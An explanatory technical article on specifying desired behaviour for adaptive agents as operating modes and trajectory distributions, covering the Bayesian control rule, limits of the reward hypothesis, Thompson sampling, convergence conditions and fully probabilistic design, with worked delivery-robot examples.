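# Specifying desired operating modes for adaptive agents without optimality assumptions

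## What an operating mode is and what leaving out optimality means

An adaptive agent is a program or machine that changes how it acts as it learns which environment it is in. Its designer has to specify in advance what acting well means, without fully knowing that environment. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents learning by trial and error, designers usually do this with a reward, a numerical score for each action whose total the agent should maximize. When nobody can write down a reward, engineers often infer one from the behavior of a person who already does the task, assuming that this person does it nearly as well as possible.

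Both answers rely on the idea of a best behaviour. Other methods describe acceptable behaviour directly, by stating how often the agent should do certain things, where it should spend its time, and which outcomes are good enough. For an agent that does not know its environment, the operating mode is one useful unit for such descriptions. An operating mode pairs a model of one possible environment with the behaviour wanted in it.

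### Agents, environments and trajectories

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and picks again. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory is the sequence of observations (or states) and actions that results. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product in which agent and environment each supply half of the factors:

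$$G(a_1,o_1,\dots,a_T,o_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid \text{past})\; Q(o_t \mid \text{past}, a_t)$$

Here $P$ is the policy, $Q$ is the environment's response, and $G$ is the trajectory distribution. Garrabé and Russo (2022), in *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control*, endorse the view that such a joint distribution is the most general description an outside observer can give of the coupled system. The designer can change only the factors that belong to $P$.

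A delivery robot may face a dry floor or a wet one. The designer wants it to drive fast on 80% of its runs on the dry floor and 10% on the wet floor. When it drives fast, it slips with probability 0.05 on the dry floor and 0.40 on the wet floor. For simplicity, this example assumes that it never slips when it drives slowly. If the robot behaves as wanted on the dry floor, a run is fast without a slip with probability 0.76, fast with a slip with probability 0.04, and slow with probability 0.20. On the wet floor, the corresponding probabilities are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90.

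The robot slips equally often in the two cases, so a designer who specified only a slip rate of 4% would not have distinguished the two behaviours. But a robot that drives on the wet floor as it should on the dry one slips on 32% of its runs.

Reward maximisation ranks trajectory distributions by assigning each one a number. In Murphy's formulation, that number is the expected sum of rewards $R(s_t,a_t)$ over the distribution, where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$, and the agent should choose the policy that makes it highest.

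### How far apart two behaviours are

A designer who writes down a distribution instead of a score needs some measure of how far the agent's behaviour is from it. The usual choice is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), also called relative entropy. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal and positive otherwise. With base-2 logarithms, it is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes that follow $p$ with a code designed for $q$.

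Let $p$ be the wanted speeds on the dry floor (fast 0.8, slow 0.2) and $q$ those on the wet floor (fast 0.1, slow 0.9). Then $D(p\,\|\,q)=0.8\log_2 8+0.2\log_2(0.2/0.9)\approx 1.97$ bits, while swapping the two gives about 1.65 bits. The order matters much more when the dry-floor target is compared with a robot that always drives fast. With the target first, the divergence is infinite, because the target gives probability 0.2 to driving slowly, which the robot never does. With the robot first, the divergence is only $\log_2(1/0.8)\approx 0.32$ bits. Putting the target first therefore rules out any agent that omits part of the wanted behaviour, while putting the agent first penalises it mainly for doing things that the target makes rare.

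### The adaptive control problem

Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, begin with the case where the designer knows how the environment responds to every action. The designer can then build in a policy that produces a "desirable" trajectory distribution, and they call such an agent tailored to its environment. One example is hitting a target with a cannon under known weather conditions. If the gunner lacks the instruments to measure those conditions, the problem becomes one of adaptive control.

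The designer has a set of possible environments $Q_m$, each with a probability $P(m)$ and a tailored agent $P_m$. The problem is to construct one agent that behaves as closely as possible to $P_m$ in whichever $Q_m$ it meets. Ortega and Braun measure closeness by KL divergence, with the tailored agent as the first argument, summed over time and averaged over the possible environments.

Ortega and Braun call each $P_m$ an "operation mode". It consists of a hypothesis, which gives the probabilities of observations, and a policy, which gives the probabilities of actions. In the first of the delivery robot's two modes, the hypothesis is that the robot slips with probability 0.05 when driving fast, and the policy is to drive fast 80% of the time. In the second, these values are 0.40 and 10%. If the robot cannot sense the floor directly, it has to infer how slippery the floor is from whether it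 slips on fast runs, because slow runs give it no information. Ortega and Braun derive a rule for combining modes, in which the agent draws a mode at random according to the modes' current probabilities and samples an action from that mode's policy.

Their definition leaves open what makes a trajectory distribution desirable. They name two possibilities, that the policy may maximise a utility criterion or that it may keep the trajectory close enough to a prescribed one. In *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, Ortega and Braun (2009) refer only to interaction sequences that the designer considers desirable. Their example is a robot that has a stock of behavioural primitives but does not know which one is correct. In *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, Ortega and Braun (2013) also state the goal as a desirable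 distribution, and only afterwards add that expected utility is the typical way to formalise it.

The definition allows a designer to write down a distribution directly, but the two simulations in the 2008 paper do not test this. Both the slot machine with ten levers and the small grid world use modes whose policies maximise reward. Utility does not appear in the paper's convergence theorem, however. The theorem's conditions concern the hypotheses and policies, wherever the policies came from.

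The framework also requires a lot of the designer, who needs a satisfactory policy for every environment on the list before the agent starts. Ortega and Braun concede that computing optimal policies is often intractable, which is a practical reason to define modes by a weaker standard than optimality.

### Three assumptions that go by one name

"Without optimality assumptions" can mean at least three things: that the method does not assume the demonstrator was optimal, that the agent does not have to maximise, or that the specification does not have to be a reward. A method can drop one of these assumptions and keep the others.

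The assumption about the demonstrator arises in methods that learn from recordings. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes the classical problem of inverse reinforcement learning as identifying the reward function that a demonstrator is optimising. A designer who only fits a policy to the recordings doesn't need to assume that the demonstrator is optimising anything. Suppose a human courier drove fast on 80 of 100 dry-floor runs. The probability of that record under a policy that drives fast with probability $p$ is proportional to $p^{80}(1-p)^{20}$, which peaks at $p=0.8$ whether the courier was careful, careless or bored. The fitted policy copies any carelessness too, so somebody still has to judge that the courier is worth copying.

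A designer can also keep the reward without requiring the agent to maximise it. Herbert Simon called this satisficing, or acting with respect to an aspiration level. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes the target as a range of acceptable outcomes, and the agent behaves differently once it has reached that range. A satisficing delivery robot would still receive a score for each run, but it would compare the score with a level the designer considers sufficient and would have no reason to improve on it once it reached that level.

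The assumption that every specification can be expressed as a reward is called the reward hypothesis and goes back to Richard Sutton. It holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent a preference between probability distributions over histories if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth governs how preferences change when the same step is added to the start of both histories being compared.

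The delivery robot falls foul of independence. By that axiom, if always driving fast is at least as good as always driving slowly, then it is also at least as good as any lottery between the two. A designer who strictly prefers the 80% mixture to both pure policies has a preference that no expected utility can represent. The arithmetic shows the same thing. Let a clean fast run score $a$, a fast run with a slip $b$, and a slow run $s$. On the dry floor, driving fast with probability $p$ earns on average

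$$p\,(0.95a+0.05b)+(1-p)\,s$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so its maximum is at 0 or 1 unless the line is flat, in which case every $p$ does equally well. The line is flat on both floors only if $a$, $b$ and $s$ are all equal, and such a reward specifies nothing. A reward can easily express a coarser requirement, such as always driving fast on the dry floor and always driving slowly on the wet one. That policy is best if driving fast earns 1 point, driving slowly earns 0, and a slip subtracts anything between 2.5 and 20 points.

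Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove the general version for Markov decision processes (MDPs) in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. An MDP is the standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In an MDP, every fixed reward has an optimal policy that uses no randomness, but some goals about the distribution of behaviour have no such policy.

Some tasks that involve only deterministic policies also cannot be expressed by a reward. Abel and colleagues consider tasks defined by a set of acceptable deterministic policies. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. Any reward that makes both of them optimal makes either action optimal in either state, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal too. They also prove that a task may be expressible by some reward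 in each of several environments but by no single reward in all of them. This result bears directly on adaptive agents. Operating modes avoid the difficulty because each environment comes with its own policy.

There are two reasonable defenses of rewards. If the designer only wants about four in five runs to be fast over a week, a reward that depends on the whole record can express that, and a fixed cycle of four fast runs and one slow one will satisfy it. Bowling and colleagues note that the four standard axioms already guarantee a reward of this kind, though it requires remembering the entire history. Alternatively, the 80% may reflect something the robot cannot see, such as couriers slowing down when the corridor is crowded. If the robot had a camera, a rule that a reward handles well might replace the mixture.

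They also raise the more basic worry that if a goal is defined as a certain behaviour, the agent has little left to compute and merely executes the policy that defines the goal. This objection is strong when the environment is known and the specification is a complete policy. It is weaker when the agent must still work out which environment it is in, or when the specification covers trajectories and the agent has to find actions that produce them.

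One can also discard the reward and still optimise. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that the reward function should be eliminated because maximising it destroys interpretability. It instead uses goals, constraints and a model of the world to determine which policies to compute. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) list about a dozen such "goal languages". They say that constrained and satisficing goals can both express more than a reward on the latest step can, but they list the computational advantages of satisficing goals as unknown.

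| Approach | Assumes an optimal demonstrator? | Agent maximises expected reward? | Specification is a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | No demonstrator | Yes | Yes |
| Classical inverse reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, once it has the reward | Yes, inferred |
| Satisficing | No demonstrator | No | Yes, with a level |
| Planning from goals and constraints | No demonstrator | No, but it optimises | No |
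| Policy fitted to recordings | No | No | No |
| Operating modes built from a utility | No demonstrator | Only within each mode | Yes |

Even if every mode is optimal for its own environment, as in the last row, the agent that combines them does not necessarily maximise expected utility over the whole set. Ortega and Braun state explicitly that theirs does not.

### Matching a distribution still minimises something

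The computation still involves optimisation without these assumptions. Fitting the courier's 80%, for example, meant maximising a likelihood. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) formulates imitation as minimising the KL divergence between two occupancy measures, which record how often the agent and the expert visit each combination of state and action. Fully probabilistic design, a method from control engineering, similarly minimises a KL divergence between distributions over whole trajectories.

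The difference lies in what the optimum means. A small divergence says that the behaviour is near the one the designer chose, and it leaves open whether that choice was best for anything. Splitting the formula shows where it departs from a reward. With $p$ now the robot's behaviour and $q$ the target,

$$-D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x)\;-\;\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The first sum is an ordinary expected reward that gives each action the score $\log_2 q(x)$. Maximizing it alone would make the robot always drive fast, because that is the more likely action in the target. The second term is the entropy of the robot's behaviour, which increases as the robot mixes its actions more evenly. Their sum is largest when the robot drives fast exactly 80% of the time.

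Reward-maximising algorithms can still solve the matching problem. Zahavy and colleagues turn it into a game played in rounds. In each round, one procedure sets a temporary reward based on the average behaviour so far, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm responds to that reward. If the delivery robot has driven fast too often, the next reward favours driving slowly. The average behaviour over the rounds converges to the wanted mixture, even if no single round produces it. With suitable choices of the two procedures, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

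## How an agent chooses among operating modes while it learns

The matching methods above require the agent to know which distribution to match. The delivery robot has two candidates, 80% fast runs for a dry floor and 10% for a wet one, but it cannot see the floor. It has to act from the first run and adjust as slips, or runs without slips, indicate whether the floor is dry or wet. Ortega and Braun call their procedure for doing this the Bayesian control rule.

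### The rule, one run at a time

The designer supplies the modes and a prior, which gives each mode an initial probability. The agent draws one mode at random using these probabilities and samples an action from that mode's policy. After receiving an observation, the agent multiplies each mode's probability by the probability that the mode's hypothesis assigned to that observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. It draws the next mode using these updated probabilities.

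Let $w_m$ be the current probability of mode $m$, or the agent's belief in it. The rule is

$$P(a_t\mid\text{past})=\sum_m w_m\,P_m(a_t\mid\text{past}),\qquad w_m\;\leftarrow\;\frac{w_m\,P_m(o_t\mid\text{past},a_t)}{\sum_n w_n\,P_n(o_t\mid\text{past},a_t)}$$

The first formula gives the overall chance of an action when the agent draws a mode and follows it. The second is Bayes' rule, though unusually it does not include the policies.

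With equal priors, the delivery robot drives fast on its first run with probability $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.1=0.45$. Suppose it does so and slips. The probability of slipping at this speed is 0.40 on a wet floor and 0.05 on a dry floor, so the belief in a wet floor rises to $0.40/0.45\approx0.889$. The probability of driving fast on the next run falls to $0.889\times0.1+0.111\times0.8\approx0.178$.

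A clean fast run is much weaker evidence for a dry floor than a slip is for a wet one. It multiplies the odds of a dry floor by $0.95/0.60\approx1.58$, so it takes five clean fast runs to outweigh one slip. Slow runs don't change the odds, so a robot that believes the floor is probably wet learns more slowly, because it makes fewer of the fast runs that could correct its belief.

### Why the robot's own speed is not evidence

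Each mode gives a probability to the action as well as to the observation, and it is tempting to put both into Bayes' rule. The results after one run are very different:

| First run | Belief in wet floor, using the rule | Next run fast | Belief in wet floor, if the action counts as evidence | Next run fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, slip | 0.889 | 0.178 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| Fast, no slip | 0.387 | 0.529 | 0.073 | 0.749 |
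| Slow | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.818 | 0.227 |

In the first row, the faulty update leaves the robot's belief unchanged after a slip. A slip is eight times as likely on a wet floor, but driving fast is eight times as likely under the dry-floor policy, so the two factors cancel. The error is worse in the last row, where each slow run multiplies the odds of a wet floor by 4.5. After two slow runs, the robot's belief that the floor is wet reaches 0.953, although it has learned nothing about the floor. It then drives slowly even more often and counts each slow run as more evidence of a wet floor. On a dry floor, the robot can settle permanently into the wrong mode.

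The faulty update would be correct if the robot were watching a courier who knew whether the floor was wet, because the courier's slow driving would then be good evidence that it was. But the robot sets its own speed by a random draw, without knowing the floor's condition, so that speed gives it no new evidence.

Statisticians who study causality call an action of this kind an intervention, meaning that somebody sets a variable from outside instead of letting it take its natural value. Ortega's web page *Thompson Sampling & Bayesian Control Rule* (2023) illustrates this with a barometer. A rising mercury column is a sign of good weather, but a person who pushes the mercury up with a pump learns nothing about tomorrow's weather. To account for an intervention, one replaces the factor that normally generates the variable with one that gives probability 1 to the chosen value. In the robot's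 update, the factor for speed becomes 1 in both modes and drops out. This requires knowing the direction of causation, because if the barometer caused the weather, pushing up the mercury would change the forecast.

Engineers have built adaptive controllers for decades without worrying about this distinction. In the version of their paper published in 2010, Ortega and Braun explain why this worked. A conventional designer chooses one policy before the interaction starts, so each action has the same probability under every hypothesis, and that probability cancels when the agent updates its beliefs. The distinction matters when the agent is unsure of its own policy and resolves that uncertainty as it interacts.

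Ortega and Braun tested the difference in 2009 with two modes. One emits the action 1 with probability 0.9 and expects the observation 1 with probability 0.6. The other emits and expects 0 with the same probabilities. Agents using the control rule always converged to the right mode. Agents that counted their actions as evidence sometimes converged to the wrong one, because each observation carries on average 0.12 bits about the true mode, while an agent already acting in the wrong mode gets 2.54 bits per step from its own actions in favour of that mode. The test is very easy because the observations do not depend on the actions, but its modes are stochastic and were not derived from a reward.

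Interventions can also make an observation more informative. Ortega and Braun describe a device with a green and a red light that tend to be on together, where either the green light controls the red one or the reverse. If the agent only observes that both lights are on, each hypothesis stays at probability 1/2, because both predict the same correlation. If the agent switches the green light on itself and the red one is then on, the probability that green controls red rises to 3/5. This is because red comes on with probability 3/4 if green controls it, but is on only half the time if red controls green, since the switch then has no effect on red.

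### The rule as the closest agent to an unknown target

Ortega and Braun derive the rule from the adaptive control problem, in which the designer wants one agent that stays as close as possible to whichever tailored agent turns out to be right. For a single action, let $R$ be the distribution that the designer is free to choose. The expected KL divergence from the right mode splits into two parts:

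$$\sum_m w_m\,D(P_m\,\|\,R)=\text{constant}-\sum_a\Big(\sum_m w_m P_m(a)\Big)\log_2 R(a)$$

The constant contains every term that does not depend on $R$. The remaining term is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when $R(a)$ equals the mixture in the brackets. For the robot's first run, the mixture gives driving fast a probability of 0.45, and the expected divergence is 0.397 bits. The expected divergence would be 0.405 bits if the robot drove fast half the time, and 0.83 bits if it behaved as if the floor were dry.

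For later actions, the designer has to average over histories as well as modes. By Bayes' rule, a mode's prior times the probability of a history under that mode equals the overall probability of the history times the belief in the mode after that history. The designer can therefore solve the same small problem separately for each history, using the updated beliefs as weights, and the solution does not depend on how likely the history was. The same argument applies to the agent's predictions of observations.

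Minimising the divergence determines the form of the answer, but the weights also depend on a separate causal assumption. Ortega and Braun carry out the derivation twice. They get the faulty mixture that learns from its own actions when they compute the probabilities of histories in the ordinary way, and the control rule when they treat past actions as interventions.

Some divergence always remains. Ortega and Braun (2012) point out in *Adaptive Coding of Actions and Observations* that the minimum equals the mutual information between the environment and the interaction, which is how much the interaction reveals about the environment. For the robot's first choice of speed, this minimum is the 0.397 bits by which its behaviour departs from the wanted behaviour because it does not know the floor.

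The calculation does not use utility. The modes can come from any source, as long as each supplies probabilities for actions and observations. Ortega's web page says that designers can create modes "in any desirable way", and gives as examples random trajectories for the agent to track, data collected from actual robots, and the equilibria of games. *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (Ortega, 2010) also derives the rule from utility, by combining a model of causality with a principle of maximising utility under limited resources. Both derivations lead to the same procedure, so a designer can use it without committing to either justification.

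### Thompson sampling and the cost of planning

When every mode's policy maximises a reward, the control rule becomes Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for trials of two drugs. If one drug has a probability $P$ of being better given the evidence so far, his rule assigns it to a proportion $P$ of the next patients and assigns the other drug to the rest. Some later patients therefore still receive the better drug even if a few unlucky early results favour the other.

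*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) states the general version and contrasts it with a greedy one. The greedy agent acts optimally for the average of the uncertain quantities, while the Thompson agent draws one possible set of values from its belief and acts optimally for those values. Greedy averaging does not carry over to operating modes in an obvious way, because the average of the robot's two floors has a slip probability of 0.225 and the designer supplied no policy for such a floor.

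Drawing a mode lowers immediate expected reward, as in a betting game that Ortega and Braun discuss. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 70% or a 20% chance of landing heads, and a correct guess pays a dollar. The overall probability of heads is 45%, so a player who maximises expected winnings bets on tails and wins 55% of the time. An agent that first draws one of the two biases and then bets accordingly chooses heads half the time and wins only 50% of the time. Ortega and Braun describe the difference as one of order: the first player averages over the biases and then maximises, while the second draws one bias and then maximises for it.

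A Bayes-optimal controller treats the unknown environment as a single known one, the average over the possibilities, and plans for it over the whole future. The plan includes any actions that are useful only for the information they reveal. The resulting policy is the best one for a given prior and utility, but the computation required grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With two actions and two observations, a plan for 20 steps has about a trillion branches. Ortega and Braun add that the planner must do all this computation before any observation has confirmed that its model is any good.

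A Bayes-optimal controller needs a utility to maximise, so it can't be used if the modes come without one. The designer could still plan ahead to reduce the divergence from the right mode over time, for instance by making a few extra fast runs early on to identify the floor. The control rule never does this, and explores only to the extent that some still-plausible mode calls for the action.

### When the agent settles on the right mode

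The convergence theorem in *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) assumes a finite set of modes, one of which predicts the true environment exactly. If two further conditions, boundedness and consistency, also hold, the agent's action probabilities converge to those of the right mode with probability 1.

Boundedness is a condition on the evidence against each mode, which is the accumulated logarithm of how much better the true mode predicted each observation. For any set of steps at which the agent followed one particular policy, the evidence from those steps must stay within a fixed distance of its average, with a probability as high as one likes. In practice, the agent must be able to recover from early mistakes, which a robot cannot do if its first slip breaks a wheel.

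Consistency concerns modes that the agent cannot tell apart. If another mode predicts everything correctly for as long as the agent follows the right mode's policy, the other mode's own policy must converge to that policy.

The proof first uses boundedness, which keeps the agent's belief in the right mode above some positive level, so the agent continues to use that mode's policy some of the time. Evidence against any mode that predicts wrongly under this policy grows without limit, and the agent's belief in that mode goes to zero. The remaining modes all predict correctly under the right policy, and the proof then uses consistency to show that they prescribe the same actions as the right mode.

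Read literally, the boundedness condition is too strict for even the delivery robot to meet. After 100 fast runs on a dry floor, the evidence against the wet-floor mode averages 48 bits with a standard deviation of 8. After 10,000, it averages 4,800 bits with a standard deviation of 80. The spread grows without limit, so the evidence does not stay within any fixed distance of its average. The robot still converges because the average grows much faster than the spread and because both modes drive fast at least 10% of the time. Ortega and Braun concede that the condition is restrictive and that they would have to weaken it to cover most real problems. In his thesis, Ortega calls the theorem a result for "a very restricted case".

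Consistency is also sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the left lever of a slot machine pays out 70% of the time and the right one 50%. A mode that predicts 70% for the left lever and 90% for the right makes no errors while the agent pulls the left lever, but its policy is to pull the right one, which violates consistency. This does no harm, because an agent that draws this mode pulls the right lever and soon learns that it pays out only 50% of the time.

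The dangerous case is when neither policy ever leads to the place where the hypotheses differ. For example, the robot might drive slowly along the wall in its wet-floor mode and slowly down the middle in its polished-floor mode. It never slips in either mode, so its beliefs stay at the prior and it keeps switching between the wall and the middle forever.

This matters more for designers who write modes by hand than for those who derive them from a reward. If two policies maximise the same utility and stay where the hypotheses agree, they are equally good under either hypothesis, so it makes no difference which one the agent follows. Hand-written modes have no such guarantee, so their designer has to check for pairs that require different behaviour but predict the same observations, and either merge them or add an action that distinguishes them.

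### When no mode fits

The theorem does not apply if no hypothesis matches the true environment, but the agent keeps updating as before. Suppose the floor is damp and the robot slips on 15% of its fast runs, while the dry-floor hypothesis predicts 5% and the wet-floor hypothesis predicts 40%. Each slip adds 3 bits of evidence for the wet floor, and each clean fast run adds 0.66 bits for the dry one. Over many fast runs, the agent becomes confident that the floor is dry if the true slip rate is below about 18%, and that it is wet if the rate is higher.

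On the damp floor, the robot therefore becomes practically certain that the floor is dry, drives fast 80% of the time, and slips on 12% of its runs. On either of the floors the designer's specification covered, it slips on only 4%. The robot's belief doesn't reveal the problem because it only compares the modes with one another. Somebody has to compare the observed slip rate when driving fast, 15%, with the 5% that the winning mode predicts.

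The designer can guard against this by adding a cautious mode with a vague hypothesis, such as one that initially treats every slip rate as equally likely. This hypothesis predicts less accurately than a correct specific one, but after enough fast runs it predicts better than specific ones that are wrong. The cautious mode's policy should still include some fast runs. Otherwise, the robot would gather evidence less and less often as it used the cautious mode more.

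The robot's two hypotheses also fit poorly if the floor changes, because both assume that it stays the same. If the floor is dry for the first 100 fast runs and somebody then mops it, the robot still has 48 bits of evidence for a dry floor, and each fast run on the wet floor removes only 0.8 bits on average. The robot needs about 60 more fast runs, with some 24 slips, before it considers the two hypotheses equally likely again. A hypothesis that gives the floor a small chance of changing on each run would let the robot respond sooner.

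With more actions available, which mode wins can also depend on what the agent does. Each policy tests the hypotheses in different situations, so the agent may keep a wrong mode because that mode's policy avoids the situations that would show it is wrong. *Thompson Sampling & Bayesian Control Rule* describes a related failure that can occur even when a correct model is available, in which the process enters a regime where the agent can no longer tell one behaviour from another.

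### Tests on a slot machine and a grid

Ortega and Braun tried the rule on two standard problems from reinforcement learning. The first is a slot machine with ten levers, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. A mode is a list of ten such probabilities, and its policy is to pull the lever with the highest one. The agent counts the wins and losses for each lever. Before each pull, it draws a payout probability for every lever from a distribution based on these counts, then pulls the lever with the highest draw. A lever with few pulls has a wide distribution, so it sometimes has the highest draw and is pulled again.

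An experiment compared the control rule with two other agents on 1,000 machines, with 1,000 pulls each. The first agent usually pulled the lever with the best record and occasionally a random one. It improved quickly but then stalled, and it found the best lever only about 60% of the time. The second used Gittins indices, an optimal solution to the version of the problem in which later rewards count for less. The Gittins agent did significantly better early on, but the control rule reached the same long-run level. Unlike the control rule, the Gittins agent needed several hours of computation in advance.

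The second test is a 7-by-7 grid. Reaching the goal earns 2.5 points and moves the agent to a random square. The grid also contains one-way membranes that earn 1 point per crossing. They form cups that the agent can enter from any side but leave only through the bottom, so an agent can learn to circle through them instead of looking for the goal. One move in ten goes astray at random.

Here a mode consists of a value for each action in each square, together with an average reward. Its policy picks the action with the highest value. With modes defined this way, the agent doesn't have to draw a complete map and solve it at every step. Ortega and Braun compared the rule with R-learning, which also aims for the highest average reward. They ran R-learning with three settings of the constant $C$, which controls how much it explores.

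| Agent | Average reward at the end (10 runs) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian control rule | 0.3582 ± 0.0038 |
| R-learning, $C=30$ | 0.3056 ± 0.0063 |
| R-learning, $C=200$ | 0.2314 ± 0.0024 |
| R-learning, $C=5$ | 0.2049 ± 0.0012 |

The control rule ended 17% above the best R-learning setting, a large gap compared with the variation between runs. The rule was slower at first and pulled ahead only after about 125,000 steps. Ortega and Braun compared it with only one other algorithm and kept that algorithm's learning rates fixed, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

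Both tests used reward-optimal modes and measured success by reward, so they show only that an agent that draws modes at random can find high-reward behaviour without planning. They do not test whether an agent with non-optimal modes, such as the robot's 80% and 10%, ends up with the desired mixture. The small 2009 experiment tested this, but only with two modes and an environment that the agent's actions do not affect. A designer of non-optimal modes therefore has little experimental evidence to rely on.

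### When switching modes delays learning

Ortega and Braun also give an example in which their rule performs extremely badly. In one environment, the agent earns a reward only by taking action A $k$ times in a row, and any B sends it back to the start. In the other, A and B swap roles. The right policy is obvious in each case. A Bayes-optimal controller takes A $k$ times, which is enough to identify the environment.

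The control rule starts with equal belief in every mode, and these beliefs do not change until the agent has seen a reward or completed a full sequence without one. Until then, the agent draws a new mode at every step, so its actions are like coin tosses. It needs about $2^k$ steps to produce the right sequence of $k$ actions by chance, which for $k=20$ is about a million steps instead of 20.

To fix this, Ortega and Braun suggest keeping the same mode for several steps before drawing again. If the agent redraws only every $k$ steps, its first block consists entirely of A or entirely of B. It either earns the reward or rules out the environment it had assumed, so it knows which environment it is in after $k$ steps, just like the Bayes-optimal controller. But the designer has to know roughly how long a block should be, and no fixed length works if the task keeps getting longer. Ortega and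 Braun consider a case where $k$ grows as ten times the square root of the elapsed time. The Bayes-optimal controller still converges in 100 steps, while the control rule in most cases never does. This case also violates boundedness, so it does not contradict the theorem.

The same remedy matters for specifications without a reward, because a desired trajectory often requires consistent choices over many steps. Suppose that one of the delivery robot's modes keeps to the left along a corridor and the other keeps to the right, and that nothing shows which is correct until the far end. If the robot redraws at each of ten points, it has only a 0.2% chance of staying on one side throughout. Otherwise it switches sides, which neither mode allows. If it draws once at the entrance, every trajectory is one that the designer specified for at least one of the two environments.

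## Desired behaviour as a probability distribution over trajectories

An agent that draws operating modes needs a finished policy for each one. The delivery robot's designer wrote down two policies, which works for a choice between two speeds. Writing a policy is much harder when the designer knows what a good run looks like but not which actions lead to one. In fully probabilistic design, the designer instead describes good runs with a probability distribution over whole trajectories, and the method computes the policy whose own trajectory distribution is closest to it. Miroslav Kárný of the Czech Academy of Sciences proposed the method in 1996 and has developed it with colleagues since.

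### The ideal distribution

Kárný calls the designer's distribution the ideal. It has the same kinds of factors as the agent's trajectory distribution:

$$G^I=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P^I(a_t\mid s_{t-1})\,Q^I(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after step $t$, $P^I$ is the policy the designer wants, and $Q^I$ is how the designer wants the environment to respond, which the real environment $Q$ may be unable to do. Kárný and Molnárová (2025), in *Discounted fully probabilistic design of decision rules*, want the ideal distribution to be high for desired behaviours, small for undesired ones and zero for forbidden ones. In *Sensitivity and safety of fully probabilistic control* (2019), $Q^I$ expresses the goals and $P^I$ expresses the constraints on the controller. *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design* (2026) says that the ideal can come from first principles or from data, and that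 neuroscientists call it a generative model.

Kárný and Guy (2006) point out in *Fully probabilistic control design* that if every distribution is Gaussian, their method becomes the classical design that minimises a weighted sum of squares. The weights then correspond to the inverse of the ideal distribution's variance. A designer who wants the robot to stay within about 10 cm of a corridor's centre line can enter 10 cm as the standard deviation. Reducing it to 5 cm quadruples the weight on the squared error.

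Suppose the delivery robot now slips on 5% of its slow runs on either floor, instead of never. On the wet floor it still slips on 40% of its fast runs. The designer's ideal is for the robot to drive fast half the time and slip on 5% of runs at either speed. No policy can achieve this on the wet floor, so the method has to find the nearest behaviour the robot can produce.

### Computing the policy from the last step backwards

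The method minimises $D(G\,\|\,G^I)$, with the agent's distribution first, so the agent can omit part of the wanted behaviour at a finite cost. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the divergence is a sum over steps, and the designer can solve the last step first and work backwards. Kárný and Guy give the general solution. When the agent can see the state, it is

$$d_t(a,s)=\sum_{s'}Q(s'\mid s,a)\,\ln\frac{Q(s'\mid s,a)}{n_t(s')\,Q^I(s'\mid s,a)}$$

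$$n_{t-1}(s)=\sum_a P^I(a\mid s)\,e^{-d_t(a,s)},\qquad P_t(a\mid s)=\frac{P^I(a\mid s)\,e^{-d_t(a,s)}}{n_{t-1}(s)}$$

The recursion starts from $n_T=1$. The penalty $d_t(a,s)$ measures how far the environment's response to an action departs from the ideal response. The policy multiplies the ideal probability of each action by $e^{-d_t(a,s)}$, then divides by $n$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Natural logarithms replace the base-2 ones used earlier.

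This policy is the best one because any single-step policy $P$ has divergence $D(P\,\|\,P_t)-\ln n_{t-1}(s)$, where the second term does not depend on $P$ and the first is zero only when $P=P_t$. So $-\ln n(s)$ is the smallest divergence the agent can still achieve from state $s$, and dividing by $n_t(s')$ in the penalty accounts for the states each action leads to.

For one run on the wet floor, the penalty for driving fast is

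$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.05}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.95}\approx 0.556$$

The penalty for driving slowly is zero, because slow runs slip exactly as often as the ideal allows. The robot therefore drives fast with probability

$$\frac{0.5\,e^{-0.556}}{0.5\,e^{-0.556}+0.5}\approx 0.364$$

This robot slips on about 18% of its runs, far more than the ideal of 5%, although it could reach 5% by always driving slowly. An agent that only minimised slips would never drive fast, but the ideal is a compromise between speed and avoiding slips, and its numbers are not guarantees. Even if the ideal slip rate were only 1%, the robot would drive fast 24% of the time.

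With two runs, the robot's first choice also depends on how it affects the second run. Suppose a slip damages a wheel, so that later fast runs slip 70% of the time. On the second run, the robot drives fast with probability 0.182 if it has slipped and 0.364 if it has not. The smallest remaining divergence is 0.492 after a slip and 0.240 otherwise. Including these amounts in the penalties for the first run lowers the probability of driving fast from 0.364 to 0.344, because a slip would make the ideal harder to approach on the second run.

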